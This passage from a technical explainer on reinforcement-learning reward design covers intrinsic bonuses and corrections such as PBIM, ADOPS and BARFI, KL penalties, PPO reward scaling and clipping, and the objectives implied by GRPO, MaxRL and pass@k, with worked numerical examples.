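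Fading a bonus also makes it smaller, and the good start may have come mostly from the smaller bonus rather than the schedule. Forbes and colleagues suspect that the standard weight of 1 was too large, and another method, described below, learned faster when they halved its starting weight. A designer who sees an improvement from fading should therefore also try a smaller constant weight.

### Paying the bonus back

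Potential-based intrinsic motivation (PBIM) keeps the bonus for the whole of training but cancels its total in every episode. The program receives each bonus as usual, and the last step subtracts them all, adjusted for discounting. Take a three-step episode with γ = 0.9 and bonuses of 0.5 and 0.4 on the first two steps. The deduction on the last step is

0.5 / 0.9² + 0.4 / 0.9 ≈ 1.062,

and the discounted total is 0.5 + 0.36 − 0.81 × 1.062 = 0.

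At any step, part of the deduction cancels the bonuses still to come. The rest covers bonuses the program has already received. The current action can't change that amount, so the ranking of actions stays the same.

The argument requires that a bonus never depend on later actions. Suppose the first step gives a bonus of 1 only if the program chooses action A at the second step. The bonus arrives before the choice, so the reward-to-go from the second step includes only the deduction, which makes A look worse by 1 / 0.9 ≈ 1.11. RND meets this requirement because it scores each screen when the program reaches it, but a bonus that designers assign after the episode, according to how it ended, does not.

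Long episodes cause a different problem, because the last reward is the most heavily discounted and the deduction has to make up for that. Episodes of Montezuma's Revenge could last 4,500 steps, and Forbes and colleagues discounted the bonus with γ = 0.99. A bonus of 0.01 on the first step then requires a deduction of about 4 × 10¹⁷ on the last. With PBIM, the policy almost immediately gave a probability of 1 to standing still, and it never scored. They ran each of two versions only once, but they also found rewards of around 10¹⁹ in the training data, which leaves little doubt about the cause. In the environments where PBIM had earlier sped up training, no episode lasted more than 640 steps. At γ = 0.99, a bonus on the first of 640 steps requires a deduction about 620 times as large on the last.

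A more general method, generalized reward matching (GRM), subtracts each bonus after a delay of D steps instead of waiting until the end. With D = 1, the program receives the current bonus minus 1/γ times the previous one, so the deductions stay small. Forbes and colleagues tried a range of delays and found that shorter ones worked better. They then trained ten policies for each of two versions with D = 1, one of which also subtracted the average bonus. Both versions scored significantly lower than the plain RND bonus (p = 0.009 with the average subtracted and p = 0.031 without).

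As with other potential-based shaping in PPO, a bonus that is later subtracted can guide the program only through errors in the critic's estimates. The plain bonus is not subtracted, so it raises the total reward for entering a new room, which is probably the incentive the program needs most in this game.

### Correcting the bonus only where it misleads

Forbes and colleagues' method, action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping (ADOPS), lets the total bonus depend on the program's actions. It uses one critic for the original reward and another for the bonus. It first compares each action's value under the original reward with the policy's average.

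- If the action is worse than average but the bonus would make it look at least average overall, ADOPS subtracts enough to put it just below average.
- If the action is at least average but the bonus would make it look worse than average, ADOPS adds enough to bring it up to average.

Otherwise, it does not change the bonus. In the invented example below, the policy chooses each action half the time, so the average combined value is 2.5.

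| Action | Original value | Bonus value | Sum | Correction | Corrected sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch the key | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.8 | +0.7 | 2.5 |
| Stay near the skull | 0.2 | 3.0 | 3.2 | −0.7 − ε | 2.5 − ε |

Training favours the skull unless the correction is applied. The correction makes fetching the key better, but only by ε, which Forbes and colleagues set to 10⁻⁷. This gap is so small that it gives PPO almost no incentive to fetch the key, so most of the learning has to come from actions on which the two rewards already agree.

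ADOPS can keep helpful bonuses that PBIM would cancel. For example, a bonus equal to the original reward doubles every return and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. PBIM and GRM would remove this bonus's effect on the total return, while ADOPS with exact values would leave the bonus unchanged. ADOPS also works in tasks that never end and does not need PBIM's assumption about later actions.

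The proof that ADOPS preserves the best policies assumes that action values are exact and that training never settles on a policy when changing one action in one state would clearly improve it. Real critics make errors, especially early in training, so Forbes and colleagues tested a variant called ADOPES, in which the weight on the correction rises gradually from 0 to 1. Training starts with the plain bonus and gets the full correction only at the end, when the critics are more accurate.

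They trained 20 policies with each of three versions: ADOPS, ADOPES, and ADOPES with half the bonus. All three finished well above PIES (p < 0.0001). All three also had a higher average score than plain RND, but only the difference for ADOPES is reported as significant (p = 0.038), and it would not pass a standard correction for three comparisons. The experiment gives good evidence that ADOPS avoids the collapse seen with PIES on this game, and weaker evidence that it improves on an uncorrected bonus.

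### Putting the original reward first

Extrinsic-intrinsic policy optimisation (EIPO), from Chen and colleagues (2022), maximises the sum of the original reward and the bonus, under the constraint that the policy earns as much original reward as a policy trained without the bonus could. To enforce this constraint, the algorithm multiplies the original reward by 1 + α and raises α whenever the policy earns less than that.

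Suppose an exploring policy earns 0.6 in original reward and 3 in bonuses, while another policy earns 0.8 and no bonuses. With a plain sum, the exploring policy scores higher, 3.6 to 0.8. The second policy scores higher once the weight on original reward, 1 + α, exceeds 15, because the policies differ by 0.2 in original reward and 15 × 0.2 = 3. If neither policy has found any original reward, both satisfy the condition, and the search depends only on the bonus.

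An exact solution would be an optimal policy for the original task. In practice, the algorithm has to estimate both returns while the policies are still learning. Forbes and colleagues point out that EIPO is not guaranteed to preserve the set of optimal policies and that it needs extra networks and computation. Their tests on Montezuma's Revenge did not include EIPO, so they do not show how it compares with ADOPS.

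### What a KL penalty makes optimal

A KL penalty depends on the policy's probabilities, so it changes the optimum in a way that designers can calculate exactly. Let y be a complete answer, r(y) its reward, and π_ref the reference model. Training maximises

E[r(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref), where KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ).

The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. Writing r(y) as β log exp(r(y)/β) and collecting the logarithms turns the objective into

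β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*), where π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

and Z is the number that makes the probabilities of π* add up to 1. The first term does not depend on π. The KL divergence in the second is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The best policy is therefore π*, which multiplies each reference probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results.

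Suppose a question has two possible answers, a right one with reward 1 and a wrong one with reward 0, and the reference model gives the right one 20% of the time.

| β | Right answer × factor | Wrong answer × factor | Best probability of the right answer | KL from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 × 2.718 = 0.544 | 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 | 40.5% | 0.11 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 × 22,026 ≈ 4,405 | 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 | 99.98% | 1.61 |

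Without the penalty, the best policy always gives the right answer, but with β = 1 the best policy is wrong most of the time, even though the reward is perfectly accurate.

The effect is stronger for answers that the reference model rarely gives. If the right answer starts with a probability of one in a million, the optimal policy gives it a probability of only about 2% at β = 0.1, and more than 50% only when β is below about 0.07. An answer with a reference probability of zero stays at zero however high its reward. A designer can gradually reduce β during training, as with a novelty bonus, which moves the optimum towards the best policy for the reward alone, but training may still not find an answer that the model almost never produces.

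An entropy bonus is equivalent to a reference-model penalty whose reference policy is uniform, giving every action equal probability. With n actions, the KL divergence from that policy is log n minus the entropy, so adding β times the entropy differs from subtracting β times the divergence only by the constant β log n. For two actions with rewards 1 and 0, the policy that maximizes expected reward plus the bonus chooses the better action with probability 73% at β = 1 and 99.995% at β = 0.1.

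An entropy bonus in the reward can also favour long episodes if its weight β is large, much as a fixed bonus per step does. With two actions, the entropy can reach log 2 ≈ 0.69 at each step, so at γ = 0.9 an agent that never finishes the episode could collect a discounted total of up to 6.9β from the bonus.

### Putting the penalty in the reward or in the loss

The gradient of the KL divergence has the same form as a policy gradient:

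∇KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[ ∇log π(y) · log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) ].

Differentiating the sum also produces the term E[∇log π(y)], but this is zero for the same reason that baselines don't bias the gradient. A trainer can therefore subtract the penalty β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) from the reward of each sampled answer, treat the penalty as a constant, and use the usual update. Alternatively, the trainer can add the penalty to the loss and differentiate it automatically. For a single choice among a few actions, the software can compute the KL divergence exactly, and both methods give the same gradient.

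A language model has too many possible answers to sum over exactly, so trainers average an estimate over sampled answers. Differentiating that estimate can give the wrong gradient, because the derivative includes how the policy's parameters affect the numbers in the estimate but omits how they affect which answers the model samples.

The plainest estimate is the log ratio itself, log(π/π_ref). Its average is the KL divergence, so the training logs look correct. But its derivative is ∇log π(y), which averages to zero, so the penalty adds noise to the updates and on average does nothing to hold the policy near the reference. *DeepSeekMath*'s version of GRPO uses a different estimate,

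π_ref/π − log(π_ref/π) − 1.

This estimator also averages to the KL divergence, but its derivative averages to the gradient of KL(π_ref ‖ π), the divergence with the two models swapped. The derivative of half the squared log ratio averages to the correct gradient on fresh samples, although half the squared log ratio does not itself average to the KL divergence.

The table shows these average gradients for the two-answer example, where the probability of the right answer is the logistic function of a single parameter. The reference probability is again 20%, and a larger number means a stronger pull back towards it.

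| Penalty | Policy now at 50% | Policy now at 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Log ratio in the reward | 0.347 | 0.059 |
| Half the squared log ratio in the loss | 0.347 | 0.059 |
| Log ratio in the loss | 0 | 0 |
| GRPO's estimate in the loss | 0.300 | 0.790 |

The gradient of GRPO's penalty is close to the correct one while the policy is near the reference, but it is more than 13 times too strong when the right answer's probability is 99%. It also leads to a different final policy, which the formula for π* no longer describes. With plain gradient steps on fresh samples, the right answer's probability settles at 92.2% instead of 99.98% for β = 0.1, and at 44.7% instead of 40.5% for β = 1. The resulting policy may still be good enough for the trainer's purposes.

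Tang and Munos pointed out in 2025 that differentiating a KL estimate in this way is generally incorrect. They also described a second mistake, which is to ignore how the choice of one token affects the KL of later tokens. Suppose the first token can be X or Y, and the policy's continuations have a KL from the reference of 2 after X and 0 after Y. If the penalty is in the reward, choosing X lowers the reward-to-go by 2β, so training discourages X. If the loss contains only a separate penalty for each token, training pulls the continuations after X back towards the reference but doesn't discourage choosing X. The entropy term that PPO implementations usually add to the loss has the same limitation, because it makes the current choice more random but doesn't reward actions that lead to states with more random choices later.

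Putting the penalty in the reward also has drawbacks. The critic has to learn to predict the penalty, and any later processing of rewards or advantages also applies to it. GRPO, for example, would divide both the score and the penalty by the group's standard deviation, so the effective β would vary between questions.

### Learning how much of a bonus to use

A designer who doesn't know whether a bonus is helpful can let a second learning process set its weight. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, train the policy on

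r(s, a) + z(s, a) f(s, a),

where r is the original reward, f is the designer's bonus and z is a learned weight. An inner loop updates the policy to increase this sum. An outer loop then updates z to increase the original reward that the resulting policy earns.

Suppose a one-step task gives an original reward of 1 for action A and 0 for action B, plus a bonus of 2 for B that is multiplied by a weight z. The policy starts at 50% for each action. With a learning rate of 1, one inner update lowers the probability of A to 43.8% if z = 1, but only to 45.0% if z = 0.9. The smaller weight gives a higher original return, so the outer loop reduces z. Once z is below 0.5, inner updates raise the probability of A, and reducing z further makes them raise it more. The outer loop can therefore make z negative, so that the harmful bonus for B becomes a useful penalty.

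Hu and colleagues trained PPO to balance a pole for up to 200 steps, deliberately adding a bonus of −0.1 for actions that brought the pole closer to upright. When they simply added this bonus to the reward, performance stayed poor throughout training. They then used their method to learn weights for the bonus. With continuous actions, two versions of the method reached about 180 steps and a third reached 130, averaged over 20 runs. The learned weights were negative, which turned the penalty into a reward. When they restarted training with the weights already learned, the policies improved faster and ended up better than those from PPO without a bonus.

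When the bonus was helpful everywhere or harmful everywhere, a single learned weight worked better and faster than state-dependent weights. State-dependent weights did better when the bonus helped with the pole leaning right and hurt with it leaning left. A designer could therefore start with one weight per bonus and make it state-dependent only if there are signs that the bonus helps in some states and hurts in others.

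Gupta and colleagues' method, BARFI, extends the outer loop to learn the discount factor, an extra reward term, and weights for both the original reward and the bonus. The outer objective is the original return minus a penalty on the learned discount factor. Training with a low discount factor gives distant rewards little weight, so the penalty favours rewards that quickly indicate whether an action was good.

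They compared BARFI with adding the bonus directly and with using it as a potential. The good bonuses rewarded actions that matched a known effective policy. The bad CartPole bonus rewarded actions that matched a very poor policy, and the doubtful MountainCar bonus rewarded high speed. The best possible score is 500 in CartPole and close to 1 in MountainCar.

| Method | CartPole, good bonus | CartPole, bad bonus | MountainCar, good bonus | MountainCar, doubtful bonus |
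|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARFI | 487.2 | 475.5 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Bonus added directly | 498.9 | 9.0 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| Bonus used as a potential | 9.0 | 500 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

BARFI loses a little performance when the bonus is good but avoids complete failure when it is bad. In the potential-based CartPole tests, good advice failed and bad advice succeeded because the potential depended on the action and the learner did not add it back. These two results are therefore weak evidence about ordinary potentials, which depend only on the state.

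In a small grid with 100 points for reaching the goal and a misleading bonus of 50 for entering the centre, BARFI learned to penalise the centre. On a simulated running robot, Gupta and colleagues quadrupled the usual penalty for using the motors. Over 15 trials, all the methods learned with the normal penalty, but only their two-level methods made progress with the larger one.

### What the outer loop costs

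The outer loop has to estimate how a change in the reward would change the trained policy. Hu and colleagues compare three ways to estimate this, for a policy with n parameters, a weight function with m parameters and a batch of N samples.

| What the estimate follows | Computing cost grows with |
|---|---|
| The weights, supplied to the policy as an extra input | m |
| The most recent policy update | N(n + m) |
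| All earlier policy updates | Nn³ |

For a policy with only 10,000 parameters, n³ is 10¹², so the third method needs approximations or a very small network. The algorithm also runs the policy twice in each round, first to collect data for the policy update and then for the weights.

Gupta and colleagues calculate how the final policy depends on the reward without following every update. Once the inner loop has converged, its gradient is zero, and they differentiate that condition. With approximations, the time and memory this takes grow in proportion to the number of parameters. Storing and differentiating the whole sequence of updates took more time and memory as the sequence grew. Their method relies on the inner loop having converged, and PPO on a large task may not converge between changes to the reward.

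With either method, the agent must still find the original reward. If every episode returns zero, changing the bonus weight has no measurable effect on the original return, so the outer loop gets no signal. BARFI first collects data using the plain sum of the two rewards, so a harmful bonus can still prevent the first success before the outer loop can correct it.

### When the reward changes during training

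Fading schedules and learned weights change the reward while the policy is learning from it. So does RND, because its predictor keeps improving. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, compares twelve families of such methods. The framework distinguishes bonuses that only vary between states from bonuses whose formula changes during training. It also examines when guarantees about optimal policies still hold if training uses techniques such as stored past experience, learned critics and reward normalisation. How fast a reward can change before learning becomes unstable remains an open question.

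PPO discards its data after each round of updates, so it avoids training on rewards computed with an old formula, but its critic can still be out of date. Suppose future bonuses are worth 3 in every state and the designer removes them all at once. The critic's predictions are then 3 too high. With γ = 0.99, this lowers the one-step error by 0.03 on ordinary steps and by 3 on the last step of an episode, so the policy may learn to avoid finishing. If the bonus instead fades over 15,000 iterations, the correct prediction falls by only 0.0002 per iteration.

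Training separate critics for the original reward and the unweighted bonus, as ADOPS already requires, reduces this problem. The algorithm multiplies the bonus critic's prediction by the current weight and adds the result to the reward critic's prediction. Changing the weight then changes the combined prediction immediately, and the critics need to adjust only to changes in the policy's behaviour or the bonus itself.

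## Scaling, clipping, normalising and discounting rewards

Training software often alters rewards even when the designers add nothing to them. It may divide rewards by a running estimate of their size, clip the largest, discount later ones, or divide each answer's advantage by a standard deviation. Papers tend to describe these steps briefly or not at all. Some of the steps preserve the original reward's optimal policies, while others change what the algorithm maximises.

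### Multiplying by a constant

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the optimal policies unchanged, but this is not guaranteed if the objective includes a term that isn't multiplied too. With a KL penalty, the best policy depends only on the ratio of the reward to the penalty coefficient β, so multiplying the reward by 10 has the same effect on that policy as dividing β by 10. In the earlier example, the reference model gave the right answer 20% of the time. With β = 1, multiplying the reward by 10 raises the best policy's probability of giving the right answer from 40.5% to 99.98%.

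If an entropy bonus is added to the loss and the software divides the advantages by their standard deviation σ, rescaling the reward doesn't change the bonus's relative weight. An entropy coefficient c then has the same effect as cσ would without the division. If σ falls from 1 to 0.1 during training, a fixed coefficient of 0.01 goes from being equivalent to 0.01 in units of the reward to 0.001, so the bonus weakens even though the coefficient hasn't changed.

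### Clipping

Clipping replaces any reward outside a fixed range with the nearest limit, which can reverse the ranking of two options. Suppose one option gives a single reward of 10 and another gives two rewards of 1. The first has the higher total, 10 to 2, but clipping rewards to the range −1 to 1 puts the second ahead, 2 to 1. Clipping can also hide how bad a failure is, since a crash with a reward of −100 and a scratch with a reward of −1 would both receive −1.

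This kind of clipping became standard on Atari games. Mnih and colleagues, who introduced the DQN algorithm in 2013, used it so that they could train on games with very different scores using one learning rate. During training, they replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1. They acknowledged that the agent could no longer distinguish large rewards from small ones. In Ms. Pac-Man, for example, eating a dot earns 10 points and eating a ghost earns 200 to 1,600, but after clipping each is worth 1. An agent trained this way maximises the number of scoring events, which may not produce the highest score.

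Clipping is harmless if every reward already lies inside the range. In Pong, where each point is worth 1 or −1, it changes nothing. A designer can find out by logging how many rewards the limit affects and comparing the clipped and unclipped returns of the same episodes. (Some designers bound a learned reward on purpose, to make it harder to exploit.)

### PPO's running scale

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, described how OpenAI's standard PPO code scales rewards. At each step, the code updates a discounted sum of the rewards so far,

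Rₜ = γRₜ₋₁ + rₜ,

and keeps a running estimate of the standard deviation of R. It then divides the new reward by that estimate.

The code does not subtract the mean reward, which matters when episodes vary in length. Subtracting a mean of 0.2, for instance, would penalise each step by 0.2 and could make it best to end the episode early.

Once the estimate has settled, the running scale is a positive constant and does not change which policies are optimal. Until then, as the policy improves and its returns vary more, the same success earns a smaller scaled reward, and the critic's older predictions become too high. If the trainer adds a KL penalty to the reward after scaling, the balance between reward and penalty also drifts. Adding the penalty before scaling avoids this drift.

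The same code then clips the scaled rewards, usually to the range −10 to 10 or −5 to 5. Rare rewards can exceed these limits. Suppose a reward arrives about once in 10,000 steps, at random, and is equally likely to be 1 or 2. With γ = 0.99, the standard deviation of R is about 0.11, so the scaled rewards are 8.9 and 17.8, and clipping at 10 reduces the larger one to 10. Before scaling and clipping, a 60% chance of the larger reward had an expected value of 1.2, more than a certain reward of 1. Afterwards its expected value is 6, less than the 8.9 from the certain reward.

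### The 2020 ablations

Three studies in 2020 tested how much such details matter to PPO. Engstrom and colleagues listed nine details that the code contained but the PPO paper barely mentioned, including reward scaling, reward clipping and a special initialisation of the networks. They trained PPO and TRPO, the older algorithm that PPO was meant to simplify, with and without these details. The table shows average rewards on three simulated robots, each based on at least 80 trained policies.

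| Algorithm | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with extras | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without extras | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO with extras | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO without extras | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |

In most comparisons, adding the extras made more difference than switching algorithms. On Hopper, they raised PPO's score by 17% and TRPO's by 21%. With the extras in both, PPO led TRPO by only 2%. A version of PPO with tuned extras but no clipped objective did well, scoring 831 on Humanoid. Schulman and colleagues had seen training without a limit fail badly on one task, so whether PPO needs the clipped objective seems to depend on the rest of the code.

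These figures do not isolate the effect of reward scaling. To measure it, Engstrom and colleagues trained agents on Walker2d and Humanoid with every combination of four extras, using five seeds and a separately tuned learning rate for each combination. The highest scores required reward scaling, the special initialisation and a falling learning rate. The researchers lacked the computing power to test reward clipping in the same way.

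Hsu, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2020), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization*, then found that dividing rewards by a fixed constant worked as well as using the running estimate on similar robot tasks. A fixed constant also has the benefit that it cannot drift. On Humanoid, Walker2d and Hopper, either kind of scaling more than doubled the average reward. The researchers suspect, but did not establish, that scaling helps because a new critic's predictions are small, so large rewards dominate the first advantage estimates.

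In one set of tests, normalising the advantages helped on some tasks and hurt on others. Dividing all the advantages in a batch by the same number changes the size of the update without changing which actions it favours, so in effect this step mostly adjusts the learning rate automatically.

The largest study, *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues, 2020), trained more than 250,000 policies on five robot tasks. It tested normalising the values that the critic learns to predict, which leaves the reward unchanged, but it did not test reward scaling. Normalising these values was crucial on two tasks, helped slightly on two, and significantly hurt performance on Walker2d. Normalising advantages made little difference.

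All three studies used simulated robots that earn some reward at almost every step, so they are weak evidence about sparse rewards or language models. Later work has confirmed that PPO is sensitive to reward scale. In Wong and Campajola's broker game (2026), multiplying rewards by 100 lowered the payoff in every run. Normalised advantages are now also used to train language models. GRPO divides by a separate standard deviation for each question, which has a different effect from dividing a whole batch by one number, as shown below.

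### Discounting and the missing factor

Discounting can change which policy is best, as earlier examples showed. Andrychowicz and colleagues treat the undiscounted return as the goal and the discount factor γ as part of the algorithm, used to make learning easier. They measured every policy by its undiscounted return and found γ to be one of the most important settings. They recommend starting with γ = 0.99 and tuning it for each task.

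Most PPO code also departs from the discounted objective in a less visible way. The exact gradient of the discounted return is

E[ Σₜ γᵗ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ) Q(sₜ, aₜ) ],

but the usual update leaves out the factor γᵗ. Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, reviewed the policy-gradient algorithms in a popular software library and found that all the implementations omitted it. Only one of the eight papers behind those algorithms acknowledged doing so.

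Policy-gradient implementations usually omit the factor γ^t from the update for a practical reason. At γ = 0.99, the factor is about 0.007 by step 500, so an exact update would hardly train the policy for anything that happens late in an episode. But Nota and Thomas proved that the usual update, without this factor, need not be the gradient of any objective function.

Their example is a task with two choices in a row, where a program earns a reward of 1 only if it chooses option 1 both times. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities of option 1 at the two steps, each with its own parameter. With respect to these probabilities, the usual update has a slope of γp₂ for p₁ and p₁ for p₂. If these were the slopes of a single function, its total change between two points would be the same along every route. Raising p₁ from 0 to 1 while p₂ is 0 adds nothing, and then raising p₂ to 1 adds 1. In the opposite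 order, the first stage adds nothing and the second adds γ. The totals differ unless γ = 1, so no function has these slopes. Restoring the missing factor makes the slope for p₂ equal to γp₁, and both routes then give a total of γ.

An update without an objective can still lead to a good policy, but Nota and Thomas also give a task where it leads to the worst one. The discount is γ = 0, and one parameter sets the probability of choosing action A rather than B in every state. At the first step, A earns 2 more than B. At the second, A earns 4 less but leads to a far larger reward at the third. The exact gradient for γ = 0 counts only the first step, so it favours A, which is also best over the whole episode. The usual update adds the differences at the first two steps, 2 − 4 = −2, and moves the policy towards B. Always choosing B gives a return of −1 with the discount and −99 without it, the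 lowest possible in both cases, compared with 1 and 99 for always choosing A.

This failure can occur only if states share parameters and their updates conflict. If each state had its own parameters, dropping the factor would only change how fast the policy learns in each state. Neural networks do share parameters, but discounts near zero are rare. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) also shows that the usual update is close to the undiscounted gradient when γ is close to 1, with an upper bound on the difference proportional to 1 − γ. Dropping the factor may therefore be an improvement when the true objective is undiscounted. It makes no difference in one-step tasks or when γ = 1, the usual choice for language models.

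### Dividing by a group's standard deviation

When answers earn 1 if right and 0 if wrong, GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation changes how much each question counts.

Let p be the model's chance of answering a question correctly. In a large group, the mean reward is p and the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). As Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, writes out, the advantages are

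- right answer: (1 − p) / √(p(1 − p))
- wrong answer: −p / √(p(1 − p))

At p = 0.05, these are about +4.36 and −0.23, so GRPO strongly reinforces the rare successes. At p = 0.95, it mainly penalises the rare failures.

The two advantages differ by 1/√(p(1 − p)). Subtracting a baseline does not change the expected gradient, so the update is the same on average as if a right answer earned 1/√(p(1 − p)) and a wrong one earned nothing. The expected gradient for the question is therefore

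∇p / √(p(1 − p)).

The derivative of 2 arcsin √p with respect to p is 1/√(p(1 − p)). GRPO therefore approximately maximises the average of arcsin √p over questions, whereas REINFORCE maximises the average of p (Davis and Recht, 2025, *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*).

The weight on a question is 2 at p = 0.5 and 4.59 at both p = 0.05 and p = 0.95, so GRPO puts extra weight on questions that the model almost always gets wrong or almost always gets right.

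The two objectives can rank two models differently, for example when one model has success rates of 0.21 and 0 on two questions and the other has 0.1 on both.

| Success rates | Average of p | Average of 2 arcsin √p |
|---|---|---|
| 0.21 and 0 | 0.105 | 0.476 |
| 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.644 |

The first model answers more questions correctly, but the second scores higher under GRPO's objective. GRPO is therefore not guaranteed to keep the original optimum when a model has to trade one question against another, for example because the model is too small. Davis and Recht point out that a model able to solve every question has no such conflict. Its optimum is p = 1 on every question under either objective, although training may take a different path there. The two objectives also share an optimum when there is only one question, because the arcsine always rises with p.

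The effect is weaker in small groups. By Davis and Recht's exact formula for finite groups, the weight at p = 0.05 is about 4.34 with 64 answers per question but only 2.47 with eight. At this p, most groups of eight contain no right answer and produce no update. Changing the number of answers therefore changes the objective as well as the amount of computation.

Dividing by the standard deviation also weakens a KL penalty in the loss. The standard deviation of a right-or-wrong reward is at most 0.5, so the division at least doubles the reward's weight. Mroueh derives how the success rate changes from round to round, assuming that each round finds the best policy exactly and the algorithm doesn't clip. With a reference model that is right 20% of the time and β = 1, the success rate settles at about 68%, compared with 40.5% without the division. A value of β tuned for PPO may therefore be too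 small for GRPO.

### Dividing by the length of an answer

In its original form, GRPO also averages the loss over the tokens of each answer before averaging over answers, which divides each answer's advantage by its length. If two wrong answers have the same advantage, the update pushes down each token of a 100-token answer ten times as hard as each token of a 1,000-token answer. Similarly, if two right answers have the same advantage, it pushes up each token of the shorter one harder. Training therefore favours short answers among right ones and long answers among wrong ones.

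Liu and colleagues pointed out this bias in 2025. It may explain some of the growth in answer length during training, which observers might otherwise take for more careful reasoning. Plotting the lengths of correct and incorrect answers separately helps to distinguish the effect of the bias from such reasoning.

If the model has only two ways of answering, the more accurate one still becomes more likely, whatever their lengths. With three, the length bias can make training discourage the second most accurate method more than the least accurate one. Suppose the model uses a good method in half its attempts and is right 50% of the time with it. It uses a 100-token method that is right 10% of the time in a quarter of its attempts, and a 1,000-token method that never works in the remaining quarter. The average success rate is 27.5%, so before dividing by the standard deviation, the short method's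 average advantage is −0.175 and the long one's is −0.275. Dividing by length changes these to −0.00175 and −0.000275. Training then discourages the short method about six times as strongly as the long one, even though the long one never works.

Dr. GRPO, a correction by Liu and colleagues, removes the division by length and by standard deviation. They reported that it kept accuracy while using fewer tokens. Dividing every answer's loss by the same number, such as the maximum permitted length, is safe because it only rescales the update.

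### Choosing the weights on purpose

GRPO's arcsine objective is a by-product of normalisation, and Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer it to the plain success rate. Other researchers have chosen an objective first and derived the update from it. The table shows the weight some of these objectives give to a question, which is the factor multiplying ∇p.

| Objective for each question | p = 0.05 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.95 |
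|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate, p | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO in large groups, 2 arcsin √p | 4.59 | 2 | 4.59 |
| Log-likelihood, log p | 20 | 2 | 1.05 |
| First 16 terms of log p | 11.2 | 2 | 1.05 |
| Success within 8 attempts | 5.59 | 0.06 | almost 0 |

Log-likelihood is the standard objective in supervised learning, where a model learns from correct examples. Its weight is 1/p, so hard questions dominate. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) approximates it with a method called MaxRL, which starts from the series

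log p = −[ (1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + … ].

The term (1 − p)ᵏ is the probability that k attempts all fail. Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps only the first term. MaxRL samples N answers and averages ∇log π over only the correct ones, and the paper proves that the expected value of this average is the gradient of the first N terms. Sampling more answers therefore brings MaxRL's objective closer to log-likelihood, whereas in REINFORCE it only reduces noise in the gradient estimate.

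MaxRL changes one line of GRPO's code, dividing by the group's mean reward instead of its standard deviation. This version also subtracts a baseline and skips questions without a right answer, so it follows N − 1 terms. If one answer in four is right, the advantages are +3 and −1, compared with +1.73 and −0.58 in GRPO. The ratio between the right and wrong answers' advantages is the same in both methods, so only the weight of the question changes.

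The paper compares MaxRL with GRPO and with RLOO, which maximises the plain success rate. On a million different mazes, RLOO with 128 attempts per maze did worse than MaxRL with four attempts, and GRPO with 128 did worse than MaxRL with 16. When a small language model trained for 50 passes over the GSM8K maths problems, the other methods peaked after about 10 passes. MaxRL improved more slowly at first but overtook them after about 30 passes and ended higher.

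The largest test trained two Qwen3 models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on about 50,000 maths problems. MaxRL matched or exceeded GRPO's single-attempt accuracy on four benchmarks. Its advantage was clearer in pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. At large k, GRPO often did worse than the original model, while MaxRL beat both in seven of eight comparisons. MaxRL needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer attempts to match GRPO's pass@k, but this saving requires a perfect checker to pick out the right answer, as in formal proofs. The method also requires right-or-wrong rewards, and the paper leaves graded rewards and PPO-style reuse of data to future work.

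Policy-gradient training can maximise pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each answer is independently correct with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, and its gradient is the gradient of p times a weight of k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹. For k = 8, this weight is 5.59 at p = 0.05 but only 0.06 at p = 0.5, so a question has little effect on training once the model gets it right half the time.

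Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026) show in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* that the best policy for pass@k with a KL penalty is also the best policy for an ordinary reward multiplied by k(1 − p*)ᵏ⁻¹, where p* is that policy's success rate on the question. A trainer can estimate the reference model's success rate once, solve an equation for p*, and then train with an existing algorithm on the rescaled reward, without needing k answers per question. They report that in maths and coding experiments this matched a method that trains on groups of answers, using a fraction of the compute.

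Solving their equation for β = 0.1 shows what pass@k gives up.

| Reference success rate | Best policy for one attempt | Best policy for 8 attempts | Its pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.995% | 56% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 99.6% | 35% | 96.8% |

With eight attempts and a checker, the success rates in the third column are good enough, and the policy stays much closer to the reference model. But a user who sees only one answer would get a wrong one almost half the time on the easier question and about two-thirds of the time on the harder one. These figures are for exact optima, which real training may not reach. On hard questions, ordinary training may stall long before 99.6%. Matrenok and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which training on pass@k got learning started on difficult tasks where single-attempt training had stalled.

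The choice therefore depends on how people will use the model. If software can test many attempts and keep one that works, pass@k or log-likelihood is closer to the true objective than single-attempt accuracy. If only the first answer counts, training on pass@k makes sense mainly as an early stage, and the trainer should judge the final model by its single-attempt accuracy.

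## Detecting and limiting over-optimisation of a proxy reward

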